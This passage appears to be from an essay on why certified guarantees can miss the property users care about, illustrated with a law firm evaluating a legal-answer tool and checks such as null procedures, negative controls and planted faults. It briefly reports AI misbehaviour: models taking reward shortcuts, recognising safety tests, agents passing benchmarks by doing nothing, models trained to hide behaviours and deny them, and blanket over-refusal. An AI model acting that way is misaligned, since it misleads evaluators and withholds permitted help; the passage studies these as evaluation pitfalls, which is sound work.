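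A second dispute is about how a test is carried out. Many Bayesians hold that once the data are in, the evidence depends only on how probable those data are under each hypothesis. Mayo objects that researchers can search through results until something fits. Certificates have the same problem if users calculate the likelihood ratio for one attempt when there were several. Suppose a supplier runs the 95%-and-5% procedure ten times, independently, and publishes only a success. As with the agent that retries at a gate, a supplier without the property then has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, while one with the property almost always does. The ratio falls from 19 to 2.5. A buyer who starts from even odds and knows about the ten attempts should give the claim a probability of 71%, not 95%.

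*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* raises the technical objection that severity doesn't converge as the sample grows unless the pass mark changes with it. For example, if the water's true mean is exactly 150, the claim that it is above 150 is false. But with a fixed pass mark of 95%, the claim passes in 5% of experiments, however many measurements each contains. Raising the pass mark towards 100% at a suitable rate as the sample grows solves this.

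### Six ways for the gap to appear

A low likelihood ratio shows that a certificate is weak evidence but not why, so the table groups the cases by what separates the certified property from the intended one. A case can belong in more than one row. Bob's does, because he chooses patients independently of their data and gives them a range that is almost certainly useless, and the average doesn't reveal this.

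| Route | Example | Accidental or exploited? | Visible from the certificate alone? | Would a stronger guarantee of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output independent of the data | Interval from a die; forecaster who balances running totals | Usually deliberate | Yes for the die, no for a verdict of "calibrated" | No |
| Silence counted as success | Filter that deletes every claim | Usually accidental | Not from the overall success rate | No, it often causes more silence |
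| Averaging over groups | Doctor whose ranges fail for all patients under 25 | Usually accidental | No | Partly, for groups named in advance |
| Formal stand-in that differs from the aim | Robust classifier that ignores a changed digit | Both | No | No, a larger radius can make it worse |
| Impossible premises | Lean theorem with a period of zero | Accidental | In principle, if the premises are stated | No |
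| Test passed by another path | Agent that does nothing; model that recognises tests | Both | No | No, if the other path still works |

#### Accident and exploitation

The same route can be taken deliberately or by accident. Bob returns useless ranges on purpose, but *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) reports that almost 19% of its prediction sets for a breast cancer dataset were empty, although nobody had tried to shrink them. None of the sets contained both possible diagnoses. The model was rarely wrong, and a conformal method lowers such a model's coverage to the target by leaving some sets empty. The paper suggests that the model's own probability may be more informative to the user in these cases.

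An automated search can exploit a gap between a guarantee and the property it was meant to certify, even if no one intends it to. Aristotle found the trivial proof of the misstated Erdős problem because it was searching for any proof that Lean would accept. Similarly, a model in training may learn shortcuts because they earn the same reward as doing the task properly.

Intent doesn't affect a certificate's likelihood ratio, but it can affect the ratios of later certificates. Suppose a test passes 95% of products with the property and 5% of those without it. If suppliers then learn how to get products without the property through the test, and half of them pass, the ratio falls from 19 to 1.9 even though the test hasn't changed. Starting from even odds, a pass would then raise the probability that a product has the property to 66% instead of 95%.

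#### What the certificate reveals

How much of the output users see often determines whether they notice the gap. Someone who asks a question and gets an empty answer knows that the filter has removed everything, but a manager who sees only a 98% success rate does not. Likewise, forecaster A's constant forecasts are obvious to anyone who reads them, but not to someone who sees only the calibration test result.

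The more obvious signs are also easy to hide. Min and colleagues point out that their trick also works with low-coverage ranges instead of empty sets. Bob could tell a quarter of his patients "0 to 1 year" instead of "0 years", so that no patient receives an obviously absurd range. If this is right for 10% of them, his other ranges need about 77% coverage, rather than 80%, to keep the overall figure at 60%.

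Impossible premises are unusual because the evidence of the problem can be visible to any reader. The Lean theorem about the Fresnel integral contains all the information needed to find the contradiction, but two language-model reviews missed it, so this visibility may not help much in practice.

#### Asking for a stronger guarantee

For coverage, the stronger guarantee would be one for each individual, which no useful method can provide without assumptions about the data. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives this by treating a prediction set as a series of tests, one for each possible answer. The set leaves out the answers that the tests reject. With 90% coverage, a test may reject the right answer at most 10% of the time. A general limit on tests then applies:

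guaranteed chance of rejecting a wrong answer ≤ 10% + distance

where the distance measures how well any data could distinguish the two hypotheses, including mixtures of the possibilities within each.

When a patient's exact measurements almost never recur, the past records look the same whichever answer is right, so the distance is zero. No method can then guarantee that it will reject a wrong answer more than 10% of the time. In the worst case, the set includes wrong answers at least 90% of the time, as it does the right one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 again.

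Any method with the individual guarantee is as uninformative as one that returns every possible value 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that this is true of every population with continuous measurements, not just specially constructed ones.

In other cases, a stronger guarantee of the same kind doesn't close the gap between the guarantee and the property, and can widen it. Any theorem follows from a contradiction, including a stronger one. A model that recognises every safety test will pass 3,000 as easily as 300. For the digit classifier, a larger certified radius would cover more images that people read as a different digit.

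Groups named in advance are a partial exception, because a separate threshold for each group works if every group has enough past cases. Requiring a minimum answer rate helps with filtered answers, but that is a different kind of guarantee.

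## How to check that a guarantee tracks the intended property

Suppose a supplier offers a law firm a tool that answers questions about employment law and is "certified 95% accurate". In the certification test of 1,000 questions, the tool declined to answer 800, answered 150 correctly and got 50 wrong. The certificate counts declined questions as successes, so the tool succeeded on 950 of the 1,000.

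The tool could reach 99% by answering even fewer questions, so asking for that figure would not help the firm. The firm can learn more from six checks, ordered roughly from least to most work.

### 1. Write down both properties

The firm writes what the certificate says next to what it wants to know.

| | Certified property | Intended property |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions? | 1,000 questions that the supplier chose | The questions the firm's lawyers will ask |
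| What is a success? | Anything except a wrong answer | A right answer that a lawyer can use |
| 95% of what? | All questions, including those the tool declined | The answers the tool gives |

This needs no data. It shows where the two properties could differ, but not how much the differences matter. For example, the last row would not matter if the tool had answered every question.

A larger test can't remove these differences. Increasing it from 1,000 questions to 100,000 would shrink the margin of error on the 95% from about 1.4 percentage points to about 0.1, but the 95% would still be a percentage of all questions.

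*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) draws the same distinction for research on how neural networks work. Researchers often propose a simplified version of a network, alter the internal values of both versions in the same way, and measure how often the outputs agree. Asiaee's method gives a valid confidence interval for this agreement, even if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop when they like them.

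In one experiment, the network classified handwritten digits, and the simplified version kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each trial used two images and replaced some of the kept units' values for one image with their values for the other. When each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, the two versions agreed about 99% of the time, and the method needed only 64 trials to certify at least 90% agreement. When the chance was 50%, they agreed about 69% of the time, and the method produced no certificate. Both estimates are sound, and more trials would make them more precise, but wouldn't settle which, if either, shows that the simplified version captures how the network works. Asiaee states that the method does not address that question.

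### 2. Run a null procedure

A tool that never answers would score 100% on the supplier's test. Nobody would buy it, so the firm also tries a more realistic null procedure, which uses the supplier's language model but answers only one question in six, chosen at random. The model gets 700 of the 1,000 questions right when it answers all of them. The null procedure gives about 167 answers, of which about 50 are wrong, so it earns the same 95% certificate. The certificate is therefore no evidence that the tool selects questions it is likely to answer correctly.

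Some benchmark developers run null procedures routinely. *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on behavioural experiments, includes a script that presses random keys. The developers ran it ten times on each task and scored it with the same code they used for the agents. After an early run, they tightened, replaced or dropped four criteria that the script had met too easily. In the later run, the script met each criterion in fewer than half of its sessions.

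A null procedure can do well on one part of a benchmark and badly on another. The agent that did well on τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing would pass few of its retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that only 5 of the 115 retail tasks accept an empty attempt.

If a null procedure passes, the certificate alone is not evidence of the intended property. A failure rules out only the procedure tested, because a more sophisticated null procedure might still pass.

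### 3. Remove the property on purpose

The third check is to remove the property that the certificate is supposed to show while keeping the tool the same. If the tool still gets its certificate, the certificate doesn't depend on that property.

#### Negative controls

A negative control is a test case that resembles the real ones but lacks the property. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) recommends using negative controls to measure the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a convincing result when the property is absent.

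The main example is software that uses brain scans to reconstruct the picture a person was looking at. If judges ask only whether the reconstruction looks realistic, a genuine one might pass 95% of the time and a spurious one 90%, because image generators make realistic pictures whatever the scan contains. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the judges must instead use the reconstruction to pick the right picture out of 100, they might succeed 90% of the time with a genuine reconstruction and 1% with a spurious one, for a ratio of 90.

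The law firm can make a negative control by shuffling the model's answers so that each one belongs to a different question and nearly all are wrong. Kamitani and Shirakawa warn that a control must go through the whole procedure, including any selection of results, or it will make the evidence look stronger than it is. The supplier's procedure includes setting how confident the tool must be before it answers. If the firm skips that step and the tool still answers 200 questions, it succeeds on only 800 of the 1,000 and loses its certificate, so the certificate appears to depend on correct answers. If the firm repeats the step with the shuffled answers, the tool becomes stricter until it answers only 50 questions, all of them wrongly, and regains its 95% certificate.

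In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran a negative control on six benchmarks meant to test whether AI models understand images. They gave four leading models of the time the questions without the pictures, and the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. A model that keeps 75% is only about 1.3 times as likely to answer correctly with the picture as without it. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions of the same kind, it beat all the leading models they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

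These results show that a right answer on these benchmarks is weak evidence that the model used the picture, but not that models ignore pictures when they have them. Some of the accuracy that remains without images may come from guessing among a few options, and some from predictable answers. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that, without images, three models answered "0" to every question in one task and were right 51% of the time. In another task, they answered "3" to every question and were right 43% of the time.

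A benchmark can also pass this control. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked for free-form answers to questions about photographs and videos. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% when it could see the material and 6.6% when it could not.

The result depends on how the control is run. In Asadi and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when it was left to assume there was one. A control that used only the instruction to guess would have underestimated how many questions a model can answer without the images. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends a more demanding control, which trains a model that can't see the images on part of the test's text and tests it on the rest. On one spatial reasoning benchmark, this raised the score without images by 17.9 percentage points.

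Researchers can also remove the property from a whole network by giving it random weights, so that it has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing methods for explaining neural networks on such a network, where many popular methods still return plausible explanations. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social reasoning in a dead salmon.

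Stricter controls usually eliminate more findings. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about what such models encode, and about 40 looked positive. Roughly 27 of those passed the first control, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest.

#### Planted faults and mutation testing

Programmers use mutation testing to measure how well their tests detect faults. They make small changes intended to introduce faults into a program, then run the tests on each changed copy, or mutant. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) explains that the tests "kill" a mutant if its output differs from the original program's, and otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. A surviving mutant usually points to a fault that the tests would miss, although some changes don't affect what the program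 does.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. A problem counts as solved if an agent's repair passes the tests that the software's own developers wrote. Yu and colleagues had a language model write extra tests for the code that each repair affects. The model also wrote plausible but wrong repairs, and when one passed the tests, the model wrote a new test to reject that repair.

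Stronger tests rejected 2,184, or about 20%, of the 11,041 repairs by the 30 best agents that had passed the original tests. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one problem, a program had to convert a database password to text before using it. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 repairs without the conversion had passed.

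New tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 problems by hand and found 53 where a new test required a detail of the official repair that a correct alternative might lack. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. Even without the new tests for those 53 problems, 1,683 repairs would still have been rejected, so overly strict tests don't explain most of the drop. The true share of wrong repairs may be higher, since *Probe to Generate* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 29.6% for the same benchmark.

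Planted faults are especially useful when nobody knows the right answers, as with many new scientific claims. *CONFIRM* (2026), which tests AI systems that analyse brain scans, therefore includes 150 claims with deliberate flaws in their methods. A sound system should withhold all of them.

*Checking Specifications*, from Certora, a company whose tools verify blockchain programs, describes a similar check for formal verification. The tool adds an impossible requirement to the end of each rule. If the rule still passes, no input reached the end, so the rule's assumptions exclude every case. Replacing a theorem's conclusion with an undefined name works in much the same way. Certora adds that passing this check doesn't show how much of the program's behaviour the rules cover, and recommends mutation testing for that.

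The law firm plants faults by changing 40 of the tool's right answers, for example by altering a notice period from four weeks to six. The supplier's grader rejects all 40, so with 95% confidence it misses at most about 7% of errors like these. But it also accepts missing answers, and planted errors can't reveal this flaw. In the τ-bench study, too, corrupting one database change in a successful run lowered the score from 1 to 0, yet the same grader accepted empty attempts at the 5 retail tasks.

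### 4. Recalculate over the answers given

The firm now leaves out the questions that the tool declined. Of the 200 answers, 150 were right, or 75%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The underlying model would have correctly answered 550 of the 800 declined questions, or 69%. The difference of about 6 points could be due to chance, so there is little evidence that the tool declines the questions the model is more likely to get wrong.

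Every procedure in the next table has a certificate of at least 95%. The last row shows a competing tool that uses the same model but has a much better confidence measure.

| Procedure, per 1,000 questions | Declined | Right | Wrong | Certified figure | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never answers | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% | none given |
| Answers at random | 833 | 117 | 50 | 95% | 70% |
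| Shuffled answers, with the threshold set again | 950 | 0 | 50 | 95% | 0% |
| The supplier's tool | 800 | 150 | 50 | 95% | 75% |
| The rival tool | 500 | 450 | 50 | 95% | 90% |

*Invented figures.*

The tool that never answers ranks first on the certified figure, and the others tie. The last column separates them, but the supplier could still raise the value in that column by having the tool answer only very easy questions.

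The firm should also ask how many versions of the tool failed to get a certificate, because when a procedure rarely issues certificates, most of the ones it does issue can be wrong, as in some of Balaji's simulations.

### 5. Report a second quantity that a null procedure cannot match

One suitable measure is accuracy at a fixed answer rate. If both tools have to answer half the questions, the rival gets 90% of its answers right. Suppose the supplier's tool gets 73%. A tool that randomly chooses which questions to answer would get about 70% at any answer rate, so it can't improve its accuracy by answering fewer questions.

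The second quantity should detect more than one null procedure. Interval stability, for example, detects Bob's procedure when he chooses patients at random but not when he chooses them by record number.

Safety tests usually fail by rewarding excessive caution. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test of whether it refuses harmful ones, so researchers also measure over-refusal, or how often a model refuses harmless requests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that models with better refusal scores tended to do worse on over-refusal, so either score alone could be misleading.

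#### Construct validity

In social science, a test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks for construct validity and produced a checklist for benchmark designers. One way to assess construct validity is to compare a test's results with those of other tests. The results should agree closely with tests of the same concept (convergent validity) and less closely with tests of different concepts (discriminant validity).

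Desai and colleagues adapted this method to 56 benchmarks and 53 models, checking whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in a similar order. BBQ is meant to measure social bias, but its accuracy score's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was on average 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks.

In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. A better score may therefore reflect better reasoning rather than less bias. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

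Among benchmarks classified as multiple choice, exact match or graded by a language model, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. Two benchmarks can therefore agree because they score answers in the same way, so a second measurement is more convincing if it comes from a different method.

These comparisons do not prove what a benchmark measures. A generally capable model may do well on every benchmark, and Desai and colleagues did not adjust for that. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often gave conflicting results, which might mean that some are faulty or that the concept has several parts.

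### 6. Ask independent judges about borderline cases

Some cases meet the formal definition of success but aren't what users had in mind. With the altered digits, for example, the researchers needed people to say what the images showed. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that a judge whose only information is a system's output can't add evidence about whether that output is true. The law firm's judges therefore need to look up the law as well as read the answers.

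Two employment lawyers review the 200 answers. Of the 150 the supplier marked right, they find 30 that are true but useless, such as "the notice period depends on the contract". Of the 50 marked wrong, 5 are right but were checked against an out-of-date answer key. The tool therefore gave 125 right and usable answers, or 62.5% of the 200. The certificate is still true, since the tool gave wrong answers to only 45 of the 1,000 questions.

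*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a way to organise such reviews, applied to 3,810 agent runs that had received full marks. One judge decides whether an agent earned its pass. If so, a second judge looks for a violation. If not, a different judge checks whether the evidence against the agent is sound. One judge's leniency or severity is then less likely to decide the result. The judges should also give reasons, since a judge can reject a bad answer for the wrong reason.

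Judges can find faults in the definition of success, but they may share a misunderstanding, and they can assess only the cases they see. If the firm's own lawyers ask harder questions than the supplier did, even the success rate based on the judges' assessments will be too high.

### Limits of the checks

A supplier can game a second quantity just like the first. Suppose the firm asks for both the answer rate and the accuracy of the answers given. The supplier leaves the tool unchanged but replaces half the test with very easy questions, and the tool answers all 500 correctly. On the other 500 it performs as before, giving 100 answers, of which 75 are right. The tool now answers 60% of the questions and gets 96% of its answers right.

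Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a program that reconstructed pictures from brain activity by matching certain image features. When researchers compared the reconstructions with the originals using the same features, they identified the right picture in about 75% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy was close to chance when they compared the pixels directly. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend using several tests that can fail independently.

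Planted faults may not resemble real ones. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and to deny them when asked. How often auditors found a behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. Auditors found it more easily in models trained on documents written for the purpose than in models trained on examples of the behaviour. An auditor's success rate on planted behaviours may therefore be a poor measure of how well the auditor would find behaviours that arise by accident.

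In ordinary software, a planted fault may be too obvious or may never take effect. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of faults planted in cloud software, notes that a change that stops a service from starting tests something different from a small defect that lets bad data spread. It advises checking that the test reaches the altered code and that the fault has a visible effect.

Good labels take a lot of work. The benchmark by Guo and colleagues began with 3,466 questions, and only 522 remained after three rounds of independent review. If each of the law firm's two judges spends ten minutes on an answer, reviewing 200 answers takes them about 67 hours combined. Yu and colleagues' automatic method cost about $5 for each problem whose tests it strengthened, but somebody still had to inspect 500 problems by hand.

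Some properties have no practical check. For example, a forecaster who knows nothing can pass any test from a very broad class of tests that experts reliably pass, so someone buying forecasts has to compare forecasters with each other or change what forecasters must submit.

### Demanding more or claiming less

Given this gap, the firm could demand a stronger guarantee, for example that at most 5% of the answers given are wrong and that the tool answers at least half of all questions. Alternatively, the supplier could keep the existing guarantee and describe it more narrowly, as "gives a wrong answer to at most 5% of questions, and answered 20% of them in our test".

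The main argument for a stronger guarantee is that people act on the headline and rarely read the definition behind it. Most people who use confidence intervals misread them, even though Neyman defined them exactly. Stronger requirements can also correct results. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

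But the stronger guarantee may be unattainable. The supplier's tool barely distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, so it would probably get no certificate under the firm's terms, which would be useful to know. In other cases, such as coverage for every individual patient, no useful method could meet the stronger requirement.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) distinguishes proving that a calculation on an output meets a stated specification from proving that the output is true of the world, and attempts only the first. Each certificate lists the assumptions it depends on, such as that a language model has correctly judged whether a document supports a claim. Users can then see these assumptions and reject any they don't trust.

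Listing an assumption also lets users measure how often it holds. One of Koomullil's certificates concerns the numbers that a search system uses to represent a text. It is useful only if changing a text's meaning shifts those numbers more than changing only its wording. This was true for 20–30% of short queries designed to be difficult and for 98–100% of long paragraphs. The proof is valid in both settings, but these results support using the certificate only for the long paragraphs.

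Narrowing the wording of a guarantee takes little effort and can't make the guarantee false, but it leaves the reader to interpret it. It also doesn't make the certified property more useful. For example, a firm that wants legal answers has little use for a precise statement of how rarely a tool gives wrong ones.

The better response depends largely on whether anyone can test the intended property. The operator of an image classifier usually doesn't know the true label of a new image, so whoever issues a robustness certificate should claim only that the prediction is stable. The law firm can have lawyers check a sample of answers, so it has good reason to insist on a guarantee about the answers themselves. Until the supplier can provide one, the judges' count of 125 usable answers to 1,000 questions is a better basis than the 95% figure for deciding whether to buy the tool.
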